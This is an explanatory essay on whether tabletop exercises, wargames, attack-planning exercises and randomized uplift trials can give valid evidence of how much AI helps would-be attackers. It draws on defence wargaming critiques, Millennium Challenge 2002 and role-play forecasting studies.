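# Can tabletop exercises and wargames produce valid evidence about AI misuse uplift?

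## What is misuse uplift, and what would count as valid evidence of it?

Tabletop exercises and wargames are staged events in which people work through an imagined crisis or conflict. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces modern wargaming to Prussia in the 1820s, when two officers wrote rules for playing out tactical manoeuvres. Emergency planners run tabletop exercises to look for gaps in their plans. More recently, governments, think tanks and AI companies have used these methods to study whether access to an AI system would help someone cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In some of these events, officials respond to an AI-assisted attack scenario written by the organisers. In others, participants play the attackers and write a plan, which experts score.

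How uplift is defined and what counts as valid evidence of it affect decisions about AI safeguards. Several large AI developers have published safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of AI capability or risk at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that companies have set these levels ad hoc and that outsiders have trouble verifying whether a model has crossed one. Anyone using exercise results to help make that judgement needs to know what kind of evidence they provide.

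### A difference between two worlds

Misuse uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, that access to an AI system causes, compared with the best alternative such as the internet alone. For a single attempt by a single attacker it is a subtraction (P stands for probability):

> misuse uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

Uplift compares an attempt made with AI to the same attempt made without it, and nobody can observe both. Someone who plans an attack with a chatbot's help might have planned it just as well from library books. A transcript in which a chatbot gives out dangerous information therefore can't establish the uplift, because it covers only the attempt with AI. To estimate what would have happened without AI, researchers need other people, as similar as possible, who try the same thing without it.

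They also have to decide what "without" means. In an invented example, a novice would succeed at some harmful task 10% of the time with textbooks, 25% with an internet search engine and 30% with a new AI model. The model's uplift is 20 percentage points against textbooks and 5 against the search engine. If an older, available AI model would have brought the novice to 29%, the new one adds 1 point. Each figure is correct for its baseline. A legislator who asks how much AI as a whole has changed the danger needs a comparison with a world without AI. A company deciding whether to release another model will tend to ask what it adds to what attackers can already get, which risk analysts call marginal risk. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the baselines for marginal risk are often hard to establish.

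Marginal risk can also mislead when the baseline moves. If each release adds one point over the last, no single release looks alarming, but twenty releases add twenty points. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one of the 16 researchers interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. Interviewees also described comparison groups whose help ranged from basic internet search to human experts.

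Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI safety institute links it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses it, means a change between model versions. Company thresholds also differ in whether they specify a comparison. Of the cyberattack thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared, Google DeepMind's does ("without generative AI") and OpenAI's two do not.

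A ratio is hard to interpret without the baseline success rate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a study of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. A fourfold gain could be a rise from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%.

### From one attacker to expected harm

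How much AI could help an attacker depends on who the attacker is. According to Chan and colleagues, lone actors gain mostly information and troubleshooting help and are still limited by their hands-on skill, while organised groups can turn the same information into operations by pooling people and equipment. Insiders can get around access checks. States may gain little relative to their already high capability, though even a modest gain could matter more there in absolute terms. An uplift figure is therefore hard to use without a specified attacker. Zhang wants developers to write down the assumed attacker before they test a model, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial.

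A sum over types of attacker, written i, puts the pieces together:

> expected harm per year = Σᵢ (Nᵢ × aᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ)

Here N is the number of attackers of one type, a is the chance that each attempts an attack in a given year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm if it does. Misuse uplift, in its broader sense of added harm, is the sum for the world with AI minus the sum for the world without it.

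Suppose 1,000 people of one type have the means to attempt an attack, one in 100 of them tries in a given year, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and each success kills 50 people. The expected harm is five deaths a year. An AI system that triples the chance of success raises expected deaths to 15 a year. If the system also doubles the share of people who try, expected deaths rise to 30, and an experiment that measured only the change in the chance of success would account for just 10 of the 25 added deaths.

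Published risk models divide the calculation slightly differently. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage, first for a world with little or no AI use. For lone attackers with biological weapons, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, splits success into whether the person could do the technical work under good conditions and whether they could do it in the real world without being stopped. Righetti lets AI change both, and notes that it might also lower the cost of an attack, strengthen an attacker's motivation or make the idea more salient.

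In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that AI added to risk through all four factors, with none playing the key role. The inputs were judgements by experts and by AI models simulating experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The result gives some support for considering all four factors, but is weaker evidence of how large each one is.

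The chance of success usually depends on several steps, all of which have to work. Anterola and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the steps before it. This matters for exercises because most of them cover only the first step. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of producing a workable plan and, given the plan, a 2% chance of carrying it out, for a total of 1%. If an AI system raises the chance of a workable plan to 90% and changes nothing else, the total rises to 1.8%, so a 40-point gain in planning adds less than one point to the chance of a successful attack. If the AI also doubled the chance of carrying out the plan, the total would be 3.6%.

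### What the four formats can measure

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants respond to a scenario. The organisers write the scenario, and participants must accept its facts. Participants usually face no opponent whose moves change the outcome. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency treats the exercise as a way to find strengths and areas for improvement. In its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the expected products are revised plans and an after-action report.

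In a wargame, people make decisions in a simulated conflict, and those decisions change what happens next. The UK Ministry of Defence counts a "seminar game", which may look like a conversation round a table, as a wargame only if the players face the consequences of their decisions. FEMA is looser and allows games whose consequences the organisers script in advance. An adjudicator decides what each move achieves. The adjudicator may be a person using professional judgement, a panel or a set of fixed rules. If the adjudicator's rule is that AI doubles the odds of a successful attack, attackers with AI will win more often because of that rule, and the organisers will learn nothing new about AI from the result.

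In an attack-planning exercise, role-playing teams write an attack plan and experts score it. Ideally, only some teams get AI, as in a RAND study that compared plans written with and without language models. An uplift trial randomly gives some people AI access and compares how well people with and without it perform a task, such as a laboratory procedure with a harmless material.

| Format | Do moves have consequences? | Is there a comparison group? | Does anyone perform the real task? | Terms it can inform |
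|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Usually not | Rarely | Officials may talk through their own jobs; nobody attacks | Harm, through weaknesses in the response |
| Wargame | Yes, as the adjudicator decides | Only if organisers repeat the game with and without AI | No | Harm, through the defenders' choices; weakly, whether and how attackers try |
| Attack-planning exercise | No, experts score the plan | In the better designs | The planning only | Chance of success, for the planning step |
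| Uplift trial | The task works or fails | Yes, by random assignment | Yes, or a safe substitute | Chance of success, for the steps tested |

No format says anything about how many attackers there are. That number has to come from outside: population data, case histories, intelligence.

### Four ways for a result to go wrong

Suppose a police force wants to know whether a chatbot would help art thieves. It recruits ten teams of students, all with internet access, and gives five of them, picked at random, the chatbot as well. Each team has a day to write a plan for stealing a painting from an invented museum, and retired detectives score the plans from 1 to 9. The chatbot teams average 5.5 and the others 4.5.

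A study has construct validity if it measures what one wants to know about. The police want to know the chance that a theft succeeds, but they have measured what detectives think of a document. A chatbot that writes smooth, confident prose could raise the score without bringing anyone nearer to the painting. Kelly and colleagues list such superficial fluency among the standard threats to validity. Where it affects the results, higher scores don't show that people became more capable. Paskov and colleagues treat the choice of comparison as part of construct validity, so a control group with only pencil and paper would have been a construct problem too. A task that was too narrow would also have been one. One of their interviewees pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied.

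An exercise has internal validity if the difference it finds comes from the factor under study, which here means that the chatbot caused the extra point. Random assignment helps because it keeps the organisers from giving the chatbot to the keenest students, although with only ten teams this can still happen by chance. A student in the internet-only group may also open a chatbot on a phone, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. The company behind the chatbot may update it halfway through, so that it refuses requests it answered the week before. Participants also know whether they have AI, which may change how hard they try. Organisers can hide the assignment from the detectives, but hardly from the students.

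External validity is whether the result holds for other people, settings and times, above all for real attackers. Students are stand-in players, meaning that they play a role they do not hold in life. They have no accomplices, no fear of prison and only a day. As Paskov and colleagues observe, researchers cannot recruit the population they care about most, so they use substitutes whose motives and constraints differ. Readers also often want to know how much the chatbot will help people after two years of practice with such tools, but the study measures only how much it helps them today. Longer and more realistic studies improve external validity, but they also give participants in the comparison group more chances to get access to AI.

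A result is statistically precise when the data are compatible with only a narrow range of effects. If scores within each group typically vary by about 1.5 points from team to team, the 95% confidence interval for the museum result runs from roughly −1.2 to +3.2, so the chatbot may have made the plans much better or somewhat worse. It would be accurate to report that the exercise "found no significant difference", but wrong to conclude from this that the chatbot makes no difference. With fifty teams in each group, the interval would run from +0.4 to +1.6. Real studies are often closer to the smaller size. Across the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median was 110 participants, who would produce only 22 plans if they worked in teams of five.

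How strict the statistical threshold should be depends partly on which error is worse. Kelly and colleagues would accept a novel causal claim only if chance alone would produce a result that extreme less than five times in 1,000. This reduces the risk of reporting effects that do not exist. In misuse research, missing a real effect may be the worse error, and a stricter threshold makes that more likely for a study of a given size.

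### Five claims an exercise might support

Sometimes the claim is only that something is possible, and one example is enough to support it. One student team noticing that the museum's delivery entrance stays unlocked at noon is enough, as long as real museums have such entrances and the detectives are right that the plan would work. Failure to find a plan proves much less, because ten teams may miss what an eleventh would see. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, similarly told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang).

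A tabletop exercise can show a gap in a process far more easily than it can show how people would decide. Whether it shows that the museum's director would pay a ransom, for example, depends on who played the director and whether the play money felt real to them. But if an exercise with the museum's own staff reveals that the night guards and the police each believe the other holds the alarm codes, that gap exists whether or not thieves ever use a chatbot, and an implausible scenario can expose it as well as a plausible one.

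Exercises provide their weakest evidence on questions of frequency. Every student team planned a theft because the organisers told it to, so we can't infer from the number of plans how many people would attempt one. The UK Ministry of Defence cautions that a wargame can illustrate that an outcome is plausible but cannot establish that it is probable, and that people may draw false lessons from a single run. Repeating a game with new players and different starting conditions makes its conclusions more reliable, though wargamers disagree about how far those conclusions can be valid. Even a hundred repetitions would only measure how often an outcome occurs within the scenario, given the organisers' assumptions about thieves.

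The last kind of claim is that AI has an effect of a certain size, which includes any figure for misuse uplift. Supporting it requires a comparison group, enough independent teams or people to narrow the range of the estimate, and an outcome with a known link to real-world success. An exercise in which officials spend an afternoon responding to an AI-assisted attack has no comparison without AI. If teams write plans with and without AI, the exercise has that comparison, but only for planning.

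## What do defence wargamers think their games can establish?

Military organisations used wargames long before AI misuse became a concern, and wargame designers have written frankly about what the games can and can't show. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, argues that games can yield valid knowledge but can also produce "valid-looking garbage", and that the profession had no agreed standard for telling the two apart.

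Rubel considers knowledge valid if it corresponds to the world closely enough to help someone solve a problem. Some problems, such as the load on a bridge, have known parts and a calculable answer. Others involve chance with known odds, or an opponent whose choices affect the result. In the hardest problems, people do not know which factors matter. Rubel puts war in this last group and argues that games are the only way to study some of its problems. The resulting knowledge is "indicative", meaning that a game can suggest possibilities and likely links between cause and effect, but someone must then judge whether they hold outside the game.

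Findings about existing gaps need less judgement. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that federal help would not arrive without a formal request. In a military game, planners discovered that none of the armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault.

Rubel makes a similar point about communication. The battle in a wargame is simulated, but the players really do pass orders and share information, so he would treat records of that activity as experimental data. He would have more confidence in the data if the organisers ran the game several times.

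### Rubel's tests

Rubel first asks whether anything happened in the game. If the only record is what participants said, he calls the event a BOGSAT, wargamers' slang for a "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". A tabletop exercise in which officials discuss an AI-assisted attack will often fail this test, and its findings should then be treated as expert opinion.

The next check is for what Rubel calls a game artifact, a defect in the simulation that breaks the chain of cause and effect. An umpire may consult the wrong table, or a screen may show an enemy unit in the wrong place. Players also cause artifacts when they lose interest or take risks they would avoid if lives were at stake.

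Artifacts can remain in software for years. Rubel describes one in an essay printed in *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a joint study by the Naval War College and CNA, a naval research organisation. In a game for military students, the commanders of the friendly air force kept complaining about their results. The staff eventually found that the simulation rated the force's tactical aircraft only 25% effective at night, a figure that predated modern infrared and night-vision equipment. An adjudicator's assumption about what a chatbot can do could become outdated much faster.

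How much an outcome means also depends on how it was decided. In what Rubel calls a rigidly assessed game, fixed rules determine the outcome. If the rules represent reality well, an analyst can work backwards from the outcome to its causes. In a freely assessed game, umpires decide the outcome, and they may choose losses that lead to the situation the organisers need next. Such a game can still expose a flaw in a plan, but it cannot show who would win.

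Luck can still decide a game with fixed rules. Rubel recounts a classroom game in which a small force crushed a larger fleet because it rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times running. The probability of that is 0.2⁵, or about three in 10,000. Someone who saw only that game's result could easily mistake a freak outcome for a typical one.

Combining results from different games is risky too. One military organisation gave more weight to findings that came up in more games. Rubel objects that the same senior experts attend game after game and repeat the same opinions. The games may also differ in purpose. A type of ship that sinks in two games may look vulnerable, but the umpires in one of them may have sunk it just to see how players reported the loss.

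Rubel's last concern is findings that sponsors would prefer not to hear, which he calls "whispers". Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese planners gamed their attack, and the umpires brought a sunken Japanese carrier back into play. Rubel defends this decision, which historians often cite as a sign of overconfidence, because a lucky die roll had given a hit to a kind of bomber that rarely hit ships. He thinks the planners' mistake was not changing their plan after someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet. He recommends that games have sponsors, or at least analysts, with no stake in the answer.

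These tests come from experience. Rubel reports no study of whether games that pass them lead to better predictions than games that fail.

### Persuasion is weak evidence

In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) try to explain why officials often leave an exercise convinced that a threat is real. They argue that readers of a novel briefly believe what they read, then discount some of it as fiction, partly because they do not have to act on it. Players make decisions in a role and live with the consequences, so the story becomes partly their own. Perla and McGrady support this with research on how people read, including an experiment in which students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president, though they admit that the experiment "doesn't prove much".

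Their best-known example of a story changing policy is Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism. It alarmed President Clinton enough that he asked intelligence experts whether it was credible. The White House ran a wargame on the subject in March 1998. After a special cabinet meeting that April, Clinton asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. The episode shows that fiction can influence a president, but not that it gave him an accurate idea of the threat, so Clinton was sensible to consult experts.

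Perla and McGrady acknowledge that games have this power "for good or ill". They warn that a game can give players false beliefs, and cite a 2001 smallpox exercise that they think greatly overstated how easily the disease spreads.

Officials' conviction after an exercise is evidence about a threat only if exercises with correct assumptions convince people more often than exercises with wrong ones. If a vivid exercise would convince 80% of officials whether its assumptions were right or wrong, learning that it convinced them should not change anyone's estimate of the threat. Exercises might meet this condition when players know the subject well enough to reject a bad scenario, but few officials know the technical steps of a biological attack that well.

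It is also uncertain whether games teach people anything useful. Perla and McGrady credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the Pacific war, but note that a 2004 game did not seem to help the Federal Emergency Management Agency respond to Hurricane Katrina. Wong and Heath (2021), in *Is the Department of Defense Making Enough Progress in Wargaming?*, found little or no empirical research showing that wargaming improves learning, creative thinking or problem solving. They also want researchers to study "negative learning", in which a game reinforces players' mistaken ideas.

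Some wargamers nevertheless make acceptance part of the definition of validity. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) presents working definitions from a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts. One of its criteria for a valid game is that the sponsor accepts it as valid. This makes sense if the aim is to get the sponsor to act, but it is a poor criterion for evidence about AI misuse, since a sponsor may accept a game because it confirms what they already thought.

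### How games go wrong

Weuve and colleagues divided a wargame into ten elements, from its objectives to its audience, and listed ways each could fail. They drew on their own experience and game design theory. In the 2017 working group, half the members listed the features of useful games, while the other half worked out how they would build a game to deceive a decision-maker. Both catalogues rest on the judgement of experienced practitioners, and they describe how games can fail but not how often.

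Many of the problems begin with the sponsor, who pays for the game and may need a particular answer. Downes-Martin and colleagues borrow three risk factors from research on scientific fraud: people think they already know the answer, their careers depend on it, and nobody expects to reproduce the experiment exactly. They find all three in wargaming, but note that a risk factor does not prove deception. A sponsor who wanted to bias a game could lead the friendly side or put advocates of a new concept on the adjudication team. AI exercises also have sponsors with a stake in the result. A company may want to release its model, and an advocacy group may want the threat to look serious.

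A game's scenario can determine the result before play begins. One way on the working group's list is to leave out an important alternative, such as cyber and electronic warfare in a game about missile targeting. An AI exercise can assume uplift in a single sentence of its scenario, by stating that a chatbot gave the attackers a working method.

Steering can also happen during play. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, the friendly side had to act fast to avoid catastrophic losses. A small group of experts on the control staff played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made quick and aggressive decisions. The players struck first and won overwhelmingly, and the game's report praised fast, networked command. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the leadership's behaviour was so unrealistic that it invalidated this conclusion.

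Adjudicators also "hand-wave", which means they allow a move that depends on a capability nobody has demonstrated, or they skip the logistics. According to Rubel's essay in *Wargame Pathologies*, this can be justified in a game about future technology if the adjudicators record each assumption. Without that record, an analyst cannot tell which results depend on which assumptions.

Most games also have to finish on schedule, so when time runs short, the organisers jump ahead and the umpires assume the decisions players would have made in between. Rubel knew of few if any reports that admitted this and limited their conclusions accordingly. Organisers also tend to run a game only once.

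Reporting is also selective. Weuve and colleagues warn against announcing that a game "validated the concept", because they think games raise issues rather than settle them. Downes-Martin and colleagues observe that stakeholders rarely read the full report and prefer the briefing given straight after play, which the group considers analytically invalid. Some reports also present findings as the players' when they did not come from play.

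### Millennium Challenge 2002

Several of these failures occurred together in Millennium Challenge 2002, which Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, calls the most ambitious and costly military simulation in American history. Congress had ordered the exercise, and U.S. Joint Forces Command wanted to use it to assess "rapid decisive operations", its concept for winning future wars quickly. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the exercise involved more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations and combined live forces with computer simulation. The scenario, set in 2007, pitted a US force (Blue) against an unnamed regional adversary (Red).

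Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the opposing force. His memo, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), is dated three days before the event ended, and the Pentagon declassified it in 2024. It quotes the official analysis plan, which defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept and did not include rejecting it.

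Early in the game, Red attacked the Blue fleet. A retired naval officer with 30 years of experience in surface warfare counted major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. The control staff ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, the staff based that number on the minimum Blue needed to continue the exercise. The officer's count was also flawed, because the linked computer models turned out not to let Blue shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. When he removed those hits, his count fell by one cruiser.

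Red also could not start a significant attack between nine at night and nine in the morning, though under a later version of the rules Blue's land forces could. The control staff refused a request to have terrorists shoot down a Blue aircraft because the computer run handling Blue's deployment could not be stopped or changed. Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have existed even if the first 50 of a new type had arrived a year early. On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions directly to Red's staff, bypassing Van Riper. From then on, he wrote, Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive enemy" commander.

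Van Riper had reason to be annoyed, and he calls his evaluations subjective. But he rated each problem separately and judged that some, such as biased news reports inside the game, had only a minor effect on the assessment. The command's final report also confirms his central complaint, acknowledging that controls on Red eventually tightened until the end state was scripted, which ensured a Blue victory.

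General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, gave the official defence at a Pentagon briefing that September. In the transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he says that Red was free-thinking but "not unconstrained". Ships and troops were available only briefly because of the war in Afghanistan, and the live landings had to go ahead. He said that organisers can easily reset icons on a screen, but not live forces. He also reported that the command was taking forward only two of its four main concepts because the other two needed more work, so it did not treat its scripted victory as proof of everything it had set out to test.

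Kernan's explanation accounts for the interventions, but the battle's outcome is still uninformative. Other findings are more reliable. During the event, the Blue commander planned an assault from a transport aircraft while in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders, and lost communications for only about 15 minutes as he moved to a ship. In Rubel's distinction, the fighting was simulated but the communication was real, so this result does not depend on how many ships Red sank. It is still limited, because everyone in the event had received the same hardware and software, and real forces often do not.

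### Craft or experiment?

The failures above could be reasons to run games more carefully or to turn them into experiments. Many experienced designers lean towards running them more carefully, and regard gaming as a craft for exploring decisions. Appleget, Kline and Burks complain that too many people in the US defence department think of wargames as computer simulations that produce quantitative results, when wargames are about how humans make decisions.

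In an essay for the 2017 working group, John Hanley, whose scale of uncertainty Rubel uses, responds to the criticism that games are not repeatable. He argues that no two wars are the same, just as no two baseball games are, so giving the same output every time does not make a simulation a better picture of war. Adding detail can even make a simulation less accurate. By his rule of thumb, a model with 5,000 random variables, each about 10% off, may be wrong by a factor of about seven (0.1 × √5,000). He adds that players consider many options they do not choose, so they explore more in one run than the path they follow.

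Peter Perla makes a related case in the same collection, pointing out that soldiers learned from the German blitzkrieg of 1940 even though it happened only once. "Games do not predict—people do", he writes, meaning that games supply insights which people use in their own forecasts. He also thinks that if several games on the same conflict end alike, someone still has to check whether the cause lies in the world or in a feature the games share.

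Hanley is right that a repeatable result can be wrong, but his comparison with baseball also supports the other side. A major-league manager can say something about whether a new pitcher has improved the results because the team plays 162 games in a regular season. One game would give him little evidence. Rubel had already raised an objection that applies to Perla's blitzkrieg example. A real battle contains every factor that affected it, including those nobody understands, so historians can learn something from its outcome that they did not know to look for. A wargame contains only what its designers and players put in, and a die roll that stands for all the other factors carries no information about them.

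Advocates of the experimental approach want to hold a scenario fixed, change one factor and repeat the game with many groups. The International Crisis Wargame is a prominent example. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reported its results from 580 players. Teams faced an invented crisis between nuclear-armed states, and the researchers varied what they told each team about cyber weaknesses in nuclear command systems. Fear that their own systems were vulnerable gave teams no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger was confidence in a cyber weapon against the other side, which encouraged more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. Because the players decided in teams, the study has far fewer than 580 independent results.

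Wargamers who see their work as a craft can object that such control has a drawback. Perla accepts that a tightly structured study may gain internal validity but lose external validity. A game simple enough to run dozens of times may leave out the improvisation and argument that made it worth playing. The two approaches can still coexist. Rubel, who doubts that a game can prove anything about war, accepts that repeated runs of a simple game can produce valid statistics on command and control, and cites an experiment that Perla helped to design.

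The dispute is narrower for misuse uplift than it looks, because neither Hanley nor Perla argues that a single game can measure how much difference one factor makes, as an uplift estimate must. They defend games as a way to find weak plans, overlooked factors and surprising choices. For example, an exploratory game might suggest that attackers would use AI to recruit accomplices, and a controlled comparison could then test how much AI helped them.

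Much defence wargaming meets neither standard. Wong and Heath, analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, say that much of what the US defence department calls wargaming is not wargaming. They say good practice is to run adjudicated games in a series, but too many events are one-offs. Wong and Heath classify events where participants take a static scenario and hand in a plan as planning, because no thinking adversary responds. The department's central repository of past games often lacks basic information on their design, scenarios and lessons, so an outsider cannot check the basis for a game's conclusions. When the department's combatant commands were asked about their wargaming staff in 2018, only one of the ten that replied planned to build a dedicated team.

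## Do players act like the attackers they represent?

When a student plays an art thief in an exercise, the organisers treat the student's choices as an estimate of what a real thief would do. To check how accurate such estimates are, a researcher can take a real conflict that has ended, hide the names, and see whether people who act it out reach the same decision as the real parties. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, have done this with industrial, commercial and international disputes, but not with terrorist or criminal attacks.

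### Acting out a conflict and imagining it

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) had people role-play six real conflicts. Each player read descriptions of one role and then the conflict, and joined a group with one player for each role. In one conflict, a nurses' pay dispute, two players were managers, two negotiated for the union and one was a mediator. The groups argued until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually in an hour or less, and then chose the option on a printed list that matched their decision. Most players were students. Other people, also mostly students, read the same material and picked the option they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same.

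In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) combined three new conflicts with five of the earlier ones. The table gives the share of forecasts that matched the real decision. "Chance" is the share expected from picking options at random.

| Conflict | Chance | Novices judging alone | Game theorists | Interacting role-players |
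|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker's deal with supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telecoms takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company's investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
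| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The role-players did best in all eight conflicts. If they and the game theorists had been equally accurate, the role-players would have had only about a 1 in 256 chance of doing better every time. The role-players' most common decision matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Before a series of talks, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate each method would be. The median guesses favored the game theorists, at 50% compared with 40% for the role-players.

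Considering each party's point of view does not seem enough to explain why the role-players did better. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked people to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision, without role-playing. Across nine conflicts, 27 naval postgraduate students, whom Green and Armstrong counted as experts, were right 31% of the time. Second-year university students were right 33% of the time, and chance was 28%. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

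In many tabletop exercises, a facilitator asks an expert what the attackers would do next, and the expert imagines the answer. Green and Armstrong's results suggest that such answers may be little better than guesses when the real decision depends on how several parties respond to each other. Someone imagining both sides has to invent every refusal and counter-offer, whereas role-players get them from opponents who are trying to win. An exercise about how attackers would react to the police should therefore have someone play the police.

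Acting can also produce information that players would not have given if asked. After New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, played the managers of the generating companies in simulated trading. The results differed so much from how they thought the market would work that they ignored them. A manager told Green that the role-play had "foretold the future". This is only one company's recollection, but it fits the experimental results.

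The advantage of role-playing is less clear for attack-planning exercises, where nobody plays the other side. In the closest case in Green's 2002 study, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. The board members shared a purpose, and nobody played the consumers. Role-players chose the real decision 76% of the time, compared with 34% for people judging alone and 20% for chance. Game theorists scored 84%, but they made only 19 forecasts, so their lead amounts to one or two forecasts. Armstrong later left this case out of the comparison because the opposing parties did not interact, and Green's 2005 study also left it out. If the case is typical, an analyst with the right training might predict a single group's choices about as well as role-players do.

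### How far to trust the experiments

The main weakness is that the 105 role-play forecasts come from only eight conflicts. Having more groups act out the nurses' strike would not show whether the method works for other kinds of conflict. Green accepts that the eight may not be representative. He also found no comparable research besides his own and Armstrong's, so most of the evidence comes from two collaborators.

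Some participants may have recognised the conflicts. The researchers disguised many of the details and excluded people who correctly identified a case, but someone could half-remember a football strike without realising it. Recognition is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the people judging alone could have remembered the strike too, and only 13% of them got it right.

The fixed list of options is a more serious limitation for research on misuse. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers drew up the list after the dispute had ended, when hindsight could affect which options seemed plausible. Five outside raters compared the options with what happened, and in three conflicts most raters thought no option matched completely. Real attackers do not choose from a list, and an exercise may be most valuable when it produces an option nobody had thought of.

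### Do elite players decide differently?

Organisers often try to recruit senior people. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) lists recruitment and bias among the problems researchers have to manage when they use wargames. There is little evidence on how much seniority matters, and the evidence from Green's experiments comes from very small groups.

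In the steel company case, Green formed eight groups in which the chairman's and financial roles went to students who identified themselves as "natural leaders" or good with numbers. Five of those groups reached the real decision, as did five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles. For the nurses' dispute, he also recruited two groups with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, while the student groups typically finished within an hour. When Green asked the experienced groups what would have happened next, both chose the real outcome. But 16 of the 20 student groups were also right, and at that rate two student groups would both be right 64% of the time.

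Experienced players show no sign of predicting outcomes better, but they may reach the same decision in a different way. That difference would matter in an exercise that measured how quickly officials respond to an attack. Green's conflicts also called for bargaining, which most adults have done in some form. After reading a page about a nurses' strike, a student can argue like a union negotiator, but no briefing can give a player the skills a virologist gains over years of practice.

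### Playing a terrorist or a criminal

A player can be much better at planning than a real attacker and still give an accurate uplift estimate, as long as AI helps both equally. The estimate is biased if AI helps the player more or less than it would help the attacker. Green and Armstrong's cases did not include terrorists or criminals, so the directions of bias given below are inferences.

Players do not risk arrest, so they can ask an AI service whatever they like. A real attacker may avoid a service that keeps records, or may ask vague questions to hide the purpose and so get less useful answers. This difference probably makes exercises overstate uplift. Exercises could instead understate uplift from AI models that people can download and use in private. Secrecy makes it hard for a real attacker to consult human experts, so a private model might help the attacker more than it helps a player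 who can consult teammates. Players also risk nothing by writing a step that could kill whoever carried it out. If AI suggests more such steps and the judges give credit for them, the exercise will again overstate uplift.

Playing a role changes how people think. Green describes an experiment in which people read the same material about a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgement. Those told to act as the complainant's lawyer gave different estimates from those told to represent the defendant. But taking a client's side is very different from holding an ideology that justifies mass killing. A committed attacker might spend months finding information that a chatbot supplies in minutes, so AI would save that person time without adding much to the chance of success. A player with only one day and no such commitment would benefit more, so the exercise would probably overstate uplift. This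 bias is among the less certain ones, because a committed attacker would also have months to learn how to use AI well.

Players are often better educated than the attackers they represent. They already know much of what a chatbot could teach a novice, so an exercise will probably understate uplift for steps that need basic knowledge. For steps where using a chatbot's answer takes skill, educated players may gain more than novices would, in which case the exercise would overstate uplift.

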